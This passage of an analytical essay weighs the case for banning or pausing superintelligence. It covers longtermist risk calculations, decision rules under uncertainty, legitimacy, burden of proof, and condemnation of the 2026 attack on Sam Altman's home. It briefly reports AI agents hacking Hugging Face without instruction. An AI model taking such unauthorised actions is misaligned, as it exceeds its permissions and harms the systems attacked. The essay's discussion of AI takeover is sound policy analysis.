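| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
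| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend, it makes sense to do a great deal to survive until Monday. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

He thinks the usual reasons for expecting a safe future are weak. Sagan hoped that people would become wise enough to handle their technology, and Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient and united. But China and India each contain over 15% of the world's population. Even a government of all countries would represent less than seven times as many people as either country's government does now, so its interest in preventing extinction would be less than seven times as great.

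Leopold Aschenbrenner makes an economic argument that as people get richer, they care less about further consumption and more about staying alive, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. But pessimists mostly fear new technology, while in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it.

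Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes this century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes combined. And a colony on Mars would probably not stop a superintelligence that had taken over Earth.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the danger, which he considers too complicated for his paper. This is the most important case for AI policy. A superintelligence with good goals might prevent wars, stop pandemics and keep anyone from building a hostile rival. People who fear an AI takeover have particular reason to take this seriously, because they already believe a hostile AI could become powerful enough to control the world permanently. If so, a friendly one probably could too.

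### Smaller estimates of the future

Thorstad also finds mistakes in how longtermists calculate the size of the future. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, is a reduction in the total risk over a billion years. Humanity would have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long only if the risk stayed below about two in a million in each of ten million centuries. Many longtermists put this century's risk about 100,000 times higher. A government can lower the risk in its own century and perhaps in the next few, but it can't make people a million years from now act carefully.

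Preventing one catastrophe is also worth less if another is likely to follow. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk from biological catastrophes. In the most favorable of their three models, this saves a year of human life for between $0.13 and $5. When Thorstad recalculates this with a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. This correction matters less for AI if AI causes most of the danger, as in Ord's estimates, because other risks are then less likely to cut the future short.

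Longtermists may also overestimate how many people will be born. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the average settles at 1.66, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, even without a catastrophe. Counting 30 billion future people along with the eight billion alive today raises the break-even risk for the ten-year policy from 1 in 33 million, on Bostrom's figure, to 0.8%. Whether the policy is worthwhile then depends again on whether the risk is 12% or 0.12%.

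Forecasts of births over many centuries are very uncertain, though. In a 2025 online discussion, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, one participant argued that low fertility can't last, because groups that have more children will eventually make up most of the population. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, and that children often don't share their parents' views on family size. The same participant pointed out that people may create enormous numbers of digital minds. Thorstad leaves these out of his population estimates but accepts that they might multiply much more easily than humans.

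Even a committed longtermist might have priorities other than preventing extinction. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum version of Thorstad's argument, mentions models by the economist Maya Eden in which increasing population growth now can be very important, for instance by staying at home to raise children. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other projects could do as much good for the far future as lowering existential risk. If so, a longtermist can't support an AI ban merely because the future is large, and has to compare the ban with those projects.

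### How far ahead can anyone aim?

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether people can influence the far future predictably enough for its size to matter. There is reason to doubt that they can, since experts often forecast politics and economics little better than chance, and their accuracy declines as they look further ahead.

He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programs would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 in 10^14. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic. He assumes that the chance would rise by one percentage point if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, and $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labor.

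The benefit after those thousand years lasts until some event makes the effort irrelevant. Humanity might die out for another reason, or a new civilization might appear that would have replaced it anyway. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that the effort still matters after t years is e^(−rt). The table shows how low r must be for the work on existential risk to do more good than public health.

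| What happens to humanity | Highest yearly rate |
|---|---|
| It stays on Earth, with about as much well-being as today | 1 in 83 million |
| It spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people per star | 1 in 7,400 |
| It spreads as above, but takes about a thousand years to move from one star to the next | 1 in 69,000 |
| It stays on Earth with 100 times today's well-being, and $1 million raises the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 170 |

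The third row uses Thorstad's change to Tarsney's model, and the others are Tarsney's own. Humanity stays on Earth in both the first and last rows, but the last is much more favorable, largely because the money achieves 5,000 times as much there.

Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to rely on single estimates. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that humanity spreads through space and, if it does, a 1-in-1,000 chance that r is one in a million or less. That is enough to make the work on existential risk at least 47 times as valuable as public health. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance that each star supports an astronomical number of digital minds, the multiple rises above 100 billion. Longtermism therefore does better on expected value, but its advantage may depend on assumptions with a combined probability of 10^−18 or less. Tarsney considers this a reasonable ground for worry about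 fanaticism, though he says more optimistic assumptions could raise that probability to 10^−8 or more.

These chances are so small partly because $1 million is a small sum. An AI treaty that raised humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by a full percentage point would be worth a great deal even in an unfavorable version of the model, where humanity stays on Earth, well-being remains at today's level and r is 0.1% a year. By Tarsney's formula, the treaty would provide an expected 60 billion years of healthy life, or two billion lives at 30 years each. That is 25 times the 80 million expected lives that a one-point reduction in risk would save among people now alive.

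A treaty that prevents extinction this century may not lower the risk of extinction over a thousand years by a full percentage point. In the online discussion of Thorstad's work, a participant argued that the easiest way to lower the risk of extinction in 2025 is to postpone it to 2026. A temporary ban could merely postpone extinction in this way if people learned nothing about safety while it lasted.

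### When nobody knows the future risk

The best reply to Thorstad is that nobody knows whether the risk will stay constant, or at what level. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% risk of extinction per year. At that rate, humanity has less than a 1-in-22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of the Stern Review's rate, the chance is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should put the chance at about 18%, nearly all of which comes from the lower rate.

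*Extinction risk and longtermism* also distinguishes ongoing dangers, such as nuclear war, from the danger of a single transition, such as the invention of superintelligence. If people survive that transition, much of the risk from it may be over. The essay estimates a 5 or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why it wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the answer was that the figure was a subjective judgment.

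The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that a 1% chance that the danger is temporary would be enough to make reducing it very valuable. If v is the value of one century of human life, a policy that removes a tenth of this century's 20% risk is worth 0.1v if the danger never passes. It is worth 160v if the danger ends after two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century. Someone who gives the temporary danger a 1% chance should value the policy at about 1.7v. With ten billion people per century, that is 17 billion lives, roughly 100 times the expected number of living people that the policy saves.

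Thorstad answers that the 1% needs an argument. The risk would have to drop by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low for as long as a million years. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as his example of a dictator named Carol who tortures all living beings for a very long time, and most such scenarios deserve extremely low probabilities. He also warns that longtermists can't keep replying that some claim has at least a 1% chance, because the small probabilities multiply. Yetter-Chappell replies that he was only explaining how expected value works, not trying to convince someone who thinks the probability is negligible.

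Thorstad is right that even a small probability needs evidence. But lasting safety through AI is much more plausible than his dictator example, at least to people who already believe that an AI could take permanent control. Someone with a high p(doom) can therefore easily defend a 1% chance of lasting safety. A skeptic who doubts superintelligence is possible has less reason to believe in either a takeover or lasting safety, and so may expect both lower risk and lower stakes.

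*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* suggests that longtermists may not need lasting safety, because very advanced technology might create an immense amount of well-being in a short time, before humanity dies out. Humanity would then not have to survive for millions of years, but this is also a strong claim about the future and needs its own evidence.

### A pause compared with a permanent ban

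If superintelligence is the only way to end the danger of extinction from other threats, concern for future generations is a reason not to ban it permanently. Suppose those threats carry a 5% risk of extinction every century, and a successful launch this century would lower the risk to 0.1% from the next century on. If each century humanity survives is worth v, the future is worth 19v with a permanent ban and 950v × (1 − x) with a launch that kills everyone with probability x. The launch is better for any x below 98%. This is close to the 97% limit that Bostrom found for people alive today, although his calculation counts longer lives for individuals and this one counts a longer future for humanity.

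A temporary ban is much easier to defend. Waiting 50 years exposes humanity to about a 2.5% risk of extinction from other threats. If launching today would carry a 10% risk of extinction, the delay is worthwhile as long as safety research lowers that risk to below about 7.7%. Waiting a century is worthwhile if the risk falls below about 5.3%. Many people alive today would die during that wait, but in this calculation their deaths count for very little compared with the lives of everyone who might live later.

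The result changes again if superintelligence would not make humanity safer. The risk from other threats then stays at 5% per century after a successful launch, and the future is worth 19v × (1 − x). If later centuries are no better with superintelligence than without it, a permanent ban is better than a launch at any risk above zero. At a 10% risk, the ban is worth 1.9v more than a launch, or 19 billion lives.

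## Acting without an agreed probability

Every calculation so far has required an estimate of the risk. A government whose advisers give estimates ranging from 0.12% to 12% may prefer a rule that works without one. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have proposed several such rules, which often lead to opposite policies. Choosing among them is partly a moral decision, because they differ on how much risk a government may take on other people's behalf and on whether harm it causes is worse than harm it fails to prevent.

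### Evidence and ignorance

A single probability doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from a research center at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. A third of the visible sides have a star, so 1/3 is a sensible estimate of the chance of rolling one. But the one star they have seen supports a chance of only 1/6, and the chance could be as high as 4/6 if all three unseen sides have stars.

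Lohn calls the 1/6 "Belief", the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the 4/6 "Plausibility", what remains after subtracting the strength of the evidence against the outcome from one. Three numbers that add up to one then describe an expert's view of AI: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I).

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I
- Probability = C ÷ (C + N)

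Two people can hold the same Belief and still give very different probabilities. A sceptical group of forecasters estimated the risk at 0.1%, and a concerned group estimated it at 25%. Lohn invents numbers that would produce those estimates.

| Group | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
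| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

On these numbers, the groups agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the real forecasters about this, but their arguments suggest that they disagreed about both. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to ask experts for both a probability and the strength of the evidence on each side.

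The probability also depends on how one treats the ignorance. Lohn's formula leaves it out. Splitting it equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe instead raises the sceptics' figure from 0.1% to about 25%, and the concerned group's from 25% to about 50%.

Combining experts raises the same problem. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another, using independent evidence, is 20% certain. If both are ignorant about the rest, the weight on both being ignorant is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Their combined Belief is the remaining 32%, and the Plausibility is 100%.

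Now suppose the experts are certain that no catastrophe will happen in the remaining cases. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.68, and they contradict each other with the remaining 0.29. Yager's rule treats the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility both equal 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%. The ten-year policy that breaks even at a 3.75% risk would be worthwhile on Dempster's figure, but Yager's range is inconclusive because it includes risks above and below 3.75%.

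Both rules assume the experts' evidence is independent, but AI experts have mostly read the same arguments. For such cases Lohn suggests a form of averaging called logarithmic pooling. When the experts' separate Beliefs are 4.5% and 6%, pooling gives 5.2%, whereas Dempster's rule can give 7.8%.

Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable". They help identify what a disagreement is about, but a government still has to decide whether to act on the evidence it has or on what the evidence can't rule out.

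### Choosing the least bad worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers it for situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely they are. He uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which one option leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and another leads to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would be wise to take the second.

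Suppose a government must either allow superintelligence or ban it. If the AI is safe, allowing it saves a billion lives through better medicine. If it is dangerous, allowing it kills all eight billion people. A ban leaves things as they are.

| Rule | What happens if the government allows AI | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin: compare the worst outcomes | 8 billion people die | Ban |
| Maximax: compare the best outcomes | 1 billion lives saved | Allow |
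| Treat both outcomes as equally likely | An average loss of 3.5 billion lives | Ban |
| Expected value | Depends on the probability of danger | Ban if it is above 11% |

Critics say that maximin assumes infinite fear of risk. Sunstein replies that this criticism is wrong if people know nothing about the odds, because they can't tell whether they are giving up a lot to avoid a tiny risk. The criticism does apply when they know that the risk is small. If the government in the example knew that the risk was at most one in a million, maximin would still require it to sacrifice a billion lives to save an expected 8,000 at most.

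The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suited only situations where people have no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is intolerable, and people care very little about gaining more than maximin guarantees them. Almost everyone would find extinction intolerable, but people differ in how much they care about the gains from AI. A comfortable person who expects only extra wealth from AI might not mind giving it up, but an 80-year-old who hopes AI will cure aging would mind very much.

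In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) uses maximin to argue for regulating AI before anyone can measure the danger, and welcomes a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers. Such requirements are fairly easy to justify because their burden is small compared with a catastrophe, but a ban would mean giving up much more.

Sunstein's view of maximin has varied. In *Laws of Fear* he called it appealing whenever there is uncertainty. In *Maximin* (2020) he called it a terrible idea for regulation in general, though attractive under certain conditions. By 2024 he wanted regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. For superintelligence, though, the worst case is extinction, and avoiding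 it may mean losing what he calls "miracles". He concludes that no simple rule can resolve the hardest cases, but that strong precautions are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe if waiting for evidence would be unwise. This supports substantial action on AI but doesn't determine whether that should be licensing or a ban.

### Disaster on both sides

Under the precautionary principle, governments should act against a serious threat even if nobody can show how likely it is. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein objects that acting and not acting both carry risks, so a government that applied the principle to every risk could do neither.

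In the table, maximin favors a ban on superintelligence only because the table lists no bad outcomes for a ban. But enforcing a ban could start a nuclear war, and doing without AI could leave people defenseless against an engineered pandemic. If either of these could kill everyone, banning and not banning have the same worst outcome, and maximin doesn't favor either, even if extinction is a thousand times more likely without the ban. If the worst result of a ban is permanent tyranny, maximin can rank the two options, but only after the government decides whether tyranny is worse than extinction.

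Gardiner's solution is to consider only realistic threats. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, replies that deciding which threats are realistic requires probabilities, and that a government that has them might as well use them in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This goes a little too far, because it is easier to judge whether a risk is above one in a million than whether it is 1% or 10%. But with a cutoff that low, there would probably be realistic threats of disaster both from adopting an extreme AI policy and from rejecting it.

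Maximin also gives no guidance on how much to spend. Phillips-Robins points out that every policy against pandemics leaves some chance of the worst pandemic, so maximin can't rank the policies. Sunstein imagines a society facing up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. By following maximin, it might spend everything on preventing one of them and have nothing left for lesser disasters that are 90% likely.

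Phillips-Robins also argues that every decision implies a probability. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors make choices about cars and strangers too, and that this doesn't show they know the odds. Both are right, because a government's decision shows what probability it is assuming but not how large the risk is.

### Can an extreme measure be robust?

A robust policy does more good than harm across the whole range of estimates that people take seriously. In one of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It is worth adopting because even the lowest estimate of its benefits exceeds its cost.

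A ban that has any real downside can't be robust if the range of probabilities includes a negligible risk, because at that risk it would have almost no benefit. It would be hard to justify even if the lowest estimate were 0.12%. Halving that risk would save an expected 4.8 million lives, but about 620 million people die every ten years, so a ten-year ban would lose more lives than it saved if AI could have prevented even 1% of those deaths. Spending several percent of GDP isn't robust either, because at a 0.1% risk it would cost Americans more than eliminating the risk is worth to them.

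The best option is probably a treaty that takes effect only if certain warning signs appear, since it would authorize an extreme measure but impose little burden until then. However, it would be useless if the signs came too late.

Robustness is also cautious in only one respect. It protects people from major mistakes by their government, but it can leave most of the danger in place. For example, it can favor safety research that removes a hundredth of the risk at almost no cost over the ban described earlier, which halves the risk but causes 20 million deaths.

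| Policy | Net lives saved if the risk is 12% | Net lives saved if the risk is 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 460 million | Minus 15.2 million |
| Safety research | 9.6 million | 96,000 |

Only the research is robust. But choosing it would be a mistake of about 450 million lives if the risk is 12%, while choosing the ban would be a mistake of about 15 million if the risk is 0.12%. The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose worst possible mistake is smaller, which here is the ban. It would keep picking the ban until the ban's own death toll reached almost 240 million.

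With only two policies and two estimates, minimax regret always gives the same answer as treating the estimates as equally likely, even though it appears not to use probabilities. Sunstein calls the assumption of equal likelihood essentially arbitrary, because knowing nothing about two possibilities is no reason to think they are equally probable.

### Legitimacy and consent

Besides doubting the forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor object on moral grounds to basing a ban on p(doom). They think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also think justification matters even more when a restriction burdens some people far more than others. Their example is restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers and users would have to give up something valuable because of a danger that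 many informed people consider speculative.

Their principle resembles public reason, the philosophical idea that laws need a justification that citizens with different outlooks can accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places this idea between two more familiar standards. One of them requires every citizen's actual consent, which few laws could get.

Tokson replies that Narayanan and Kapoor's principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Governments regulate greenhouse gases and genetically modified crops even though reasonable people dispute the dangers. Applied strictly, the principle would let a thoughtful anarchist veto every law. It is more convincing if more severe measures require more widely accepted reasons. A disputed forecast can justify a reporting requirement, but a 20-year prison sentence needs a reason that more people can accept.

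Allowing AI development also relies on the controversial belief that the danger is small enough to tolerate. If companies build superintelligence, people who reject that belief will face the risk anyway. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from a principle that many libertarians would accept. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, the matter is between them and the seller. If it endangers people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can make their own rules. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, it is a matter for treaties.

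A state shares responsibility for the risks it permits an AI company to take, because the company depends on the state to protect its property and enforce its contracts. States also routinely forbid people to endanger others. Both points weaken the reply that a state is more responsible for what it forbids than for what it permits.

Consent can't be an absolute requirement either, because nobody could drive a car if every pedestrian had to agree first. The size of the risk also matters. Even a 0.12% chance of extinction is about 1,200 times the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, and everybody on Earth would face it. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion can reasonably say that building AI needs no more permission than driving does.

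A ban would also endanger people who never agreed to it, such as patients waiting for medicines, and civilians if enforcing it led to war. Since either choice imposes risks on people who object, the better question is who has the authority to decide. A legislature can decide for its own citizens. Nobody represents the whole world, but a treaty ratified by most governments would come closer than a decision by a few companies or by the United States alone.

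Governments could also give a less controversial reason for restricting AI than a 10% chance of extinction. A reader of AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's blog, points out that if a spaceship full of giant aliens landed, nobody would have the data to estimate p(doom), but people would still expect the government to keep the aliens away from the public until it understood them better. The comparison is imperfect, because people design AI systems and already benefit from them. Still, more people can accept that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence than accept any particular probability. This lack of knowledge is a much better reason for a temporary restriction, while researchers learn more, than for a permanent one.

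### Who bears the burden of proof?

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want to restrict AI. They add that if anyone ever argued for restrictions because the risk was low, possible underestimates would deserve the same scrutiny. The statistician Nassim Taleb and his colleagues take the opposite view of technologies that could harm an entire system. According to Sunstein, they argue that a lack of observed harm doesn't show that such a technology is safe, and so can't justify exposing everyone to it.

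Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) describes the dispute as a choice between two legal defaults. A precautionary default requires developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, while a "proactionary" default lets them release it unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. Licensing is precautionary, but most software has always been released under the proactionary default.

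Who bears the burden of proof can matter more than the disagreement between optimists and pessimists. In Lohn's example, both groups have a Belief in catastrophe of only 0.05%, so neither group's evidence is nearly enough to prove danger if that burden falls on advocates of a ban. But the Plausibility of a catastrophe is about 50% even for the sceptics, so developers would fail by either group's standards if they had to prove safety.

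A government can also express the burden of proof as a weight on certain harms. Expected value favored banning AI if the probability of danger was above a threshold of 11%. Suppose the government counts harm from its own coercion double, so that losing a billion lives to an unnecessary ban is as bad as losing two billion. The threshold then rises to 20%. If it instead counts deaths double when a company imposes them on people who never agreed to the risk, the threshold falls to about 6%. Two ministers who both put the danger at 10% could therefore disagree about the ban only because they place the burden of proof differently.

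It may be best to divide the burden of proof. A company that wants to release a system capable of killing strangers should have to provide evidence that the system is safe, and a government that wants to forbid a whole field of research for decades should have to show that milder rules wouldn't be enough. It is hard to show that milder rules wouldn't be enough, but advocates of a ban would find it easier if companies had already tried and failed to provide evidence of safety.

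### Lawful force and private violence

Even a justified ban doesn't justify every means of enforcing it. Most moral views that permit states to use force require that milder methods have failed, that the harm is proportionate to the danger, and that people have had fair warning. Fining a company that trains a forbidden model easily meets these conditions. Bombing a foreign data center is much harder to defend, because it could kill guards and technicians who didn't decide to train the model, in a country that may never have agreed to the ban.

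Someone who judges actions only by their results could accept such an attack if it lowered the expected number of deaths. Someone who believes in strong rights against being killed would need a higher probability of catastrophe, because they might accept the attack only as defense against a serious and fairly certain threat. If a training run were 90% likely to kill everyone, destroying the data center would look like self-defense, but at 0.1% it would look more like killing people on suspicion. On the strictest versions of the rights-based view, no probability would be enough.

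Yudkowsky thinks the force behind a treaty should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". People can learn what the law forbids and stay safe by obeying it, though he admits that predictable laws can still be terribly unjust. Obeying the law doesn't protect people from violence by private individuals, since anyone might become a target for reasons they couldn't know in advance.

This distinction became urgent on 10 April 2026, when someone firebombed the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. The suspect had recently written that advances in AI would lead to human extinction, according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and arson. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported no clear trend of violence over AI.

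Groups that campaign against dangerous AI immediately condemned the attack. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) rejected "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server but had no role in the organization. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). The institute has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to save everyone, including Altman.

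Some opponents of regulation argue that anyone who truly expects extinction must favor violence. Yudkowsky answers that being certain of a danger is no reason for violence that wouldn't prevent it. A parent who is certain their child has terminal cancer still has no reason to kill puppies, because it wouldn't cure the child. In his view, shutting down 5% of AI research by force would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity.

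This argument is correct, but the prohibition shouldn't depend on it alone. Yudkowsky says that nonviolent movements succeed more often, and a reader of his essay cites a 2021 review of experiments in which nonviolent protest increased support for a cause while violent protest had no clear effect. Another reader objects that such experiments miss the long-term effects of intimidation. If private violence were wrong only because it fails, someone who believed it would succeed this time would have no reason to hold back. Zvi Mowshowitz avoids this problem in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* by stating that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective".

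Many moral views support him. People have rights that others may not violate merely because they expect good results. Even those who care only about results have reason to want a firm rule against such attacks, because estimates of p(doom) vary enormously and a private attacker answers to nobody before acting on one. Permission to attack would also extend to people on the other side. Someone who believed superintelligence would soon cure aging could count about 170,000 deaths for every day of delay and claim an equally strong reason to attack the legislators who voted for a ban.

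One of Yudkowsky's readers objects that lawful force and state force are not always the same. The reader cites the English Civil War, arguing that Parliament fought Charles I because he had broken the rules. Many moral views allow resistance to a government that has destroyed every lawful means of opposing it. But opponents of superintelligence can still publish, protest, vote and lobby for a treaty, and losing a vote on AI policy doesn't make a government a tyranny.

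## Whether critics object to the facts or to the values

Critics reject a ban on superintelligence for different reasons, and those reasons determine what could change their minds. Strong evidence of a 20% risk might persuade someone who now thinks the risk is close to zero, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks no danger could justify the coercion a ban requires.

One way to sort many of these objections is to ask whether the critic would still reject the policy if they accepted the advocate's probability and date. If not, the objection is empirical and concerns premises 1 and 2. If so, the objection may concern values, but the critic may also think that the policy wouldn't work or would cost too much, which are mostly empirical claims. If the critic would still reject the policy even if it worked as well and cost as little as its advocates say, the objection is moral.

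Whether a critic objects to the facts or to the values can depend on the policy and on the probability of catastrophe. Someone might accept licensing at a 1% risk but a global ban only at 30%. Critics rarely say what they would support if they were wrong about the facts, so readers usually have to infer this from the critics' reasons.

### LeCun disputes the danger

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and now has his own company, AMI Labs. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable" and blames them on poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain AI agents.

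In a talk summarized in dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he said human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, though probably not from language models. He expects engineers to make it safe by building in guardrails, much as they make aircraft safe. On a podcast he argued that people's own AI assistants would block manipulative AI the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. He added that breakthroughs spread too quickly to give anyone a lasting advantage.

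In October 2026, Yann LeCun spoke in Seoul against slowing AI down. According to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that a system able to dominate humanity can't suddenly appear, because AI improves gradually in many fields.

These are all factual claims, and they would be wrong or beside the point if the danger were as great as advocates of a ban think. LeCun's objection is therefore mainly empirical. If he changed his mind about the danger, he might still doubt that a ban would work, but he might support licensing, since aircraft are safe partly because of regulation. The weak point in his comparison with aircraft is that engineers learned from many crashes, whereas Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, argues that people get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

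Two other prominent critics dispute the facts. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, accepts that AI has many real risks but rejects the idea that it will kill everyone by 2030. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) adds that constant attention to such "fantasies" has made the real harms worse. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026). He doesn't mind people discussing it occasionally but thinks it is very harmful as the dominant topic. Both complaints about attention would be much weaker if the danger were real and close.

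Critics also question the motives of people who warn about AI. LeCun says that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members have long worried about AI. Jordan says young employees who resign from AI companies know they will get attention. If true, these accusations are a reason to trust those people's forecasts less, which affects premise 1. They give no reason to reject a policy once a critic has accepted the probability.

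### Torres objects to the goal

The philosopher Émile Torres objects to what many people in the AI safety movement hope to achieve, and in *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) warns readers that "safety" in this debate doesn't mean what they think. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) reports belonging to the movement from 2009 to 2019. Torres now calls it TESCREAL, a name they also use for the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley. Some people in Silicon Valley would be happy for AI to replace humanity. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that many who reject this still want something similar. They hope an aligned superintelligence will let them merge with machines or upload their minds to computers, and that the resulting posthumans will then take over from our biological species. Torres considers this also a form of support for human extinction.

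Torres's moral objection is to the reasons some people have for fearing an AI catastrophe. It doesn't depend on the probability that AI will escape control, and would apply even if everyone knew that superintelligence would do exactly what its developers wanted. A government could share this objection and still ban superintelligence. The case for a ban is stronger if superintelligence would end our species even under its developers' control.

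The objection also shows how a moral disagreement can look like a disagreement about facts. Suppose two people agree that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a 30% chance of leading to posthumans who peacefully replace our species, and a 60% chance of doing neither. One would welcome the posthumans and puts p(doom) at 10%, while the other considers their arrival a catastrophe and puts it at 40%. Anyone who compared only these totals would think the second person was four times as pessimistic about the technology, even though both made the same forecasts.

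### Priorities and power

In May 2023 many AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan disagreed, arguing in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that other risks from AI are as important and much more urgent.

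Lazar and colleagues came close to applying the sorting test. They wrote that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, company leaders should shut down their data centers at once and hand everything over to national governments, and researchers should stop trying to make the systems safe and call for their elimination. Lazar and colleagues assumed that most signatories instead expected the danger to come only after a scientific advance that nobody could foresee.

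This part of their objection depends on premise 2, the timing. It was a reasonable reply in 2023 but is a weak one to people who now expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027. They can accept the reasoning and conclude that the data centers should close. But Lazar and colleagues were accusing the signatories of inconsistency, and didn't promise to support a shutdown themselves if the forecasts changed.

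Their other main objection is about power. They think the greatest risks from technology have come from the people who control it, and that the executives who signed the statement had proposed rules that would strengthen their own position. They also expect that people using AI will be able to cause any given harm long before a rogue AI could. Someone who accepted a 10% estimate of extinction risk could still oppose a licensing system designed by the largest companies. But this is mostly an empirical objection to one kind of policy, and it is much weaker against a ban that would deprive those companies of their most ambitious product.

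Some of the remaining disagreement is moral. Lazar and colleagues give great weight to inequality and lost freedom, and a forecast can't be used to determine how these compare with a small chance of extinction. They also ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supports creating "god-like" AI at all, which is a question about consent and could count in favor of a ban.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) also argues that researchers should use their limited resources to address more urgent harms first, though it accepts that very capable AI could pose extreme risks. This argument about priorities is stronger against safety spending, which competes with other research for money, than against a ban. A legislature can prohibit superintelligence without taking funds away from work on fraud or discrimination, though passing the ban would take up some of its time.

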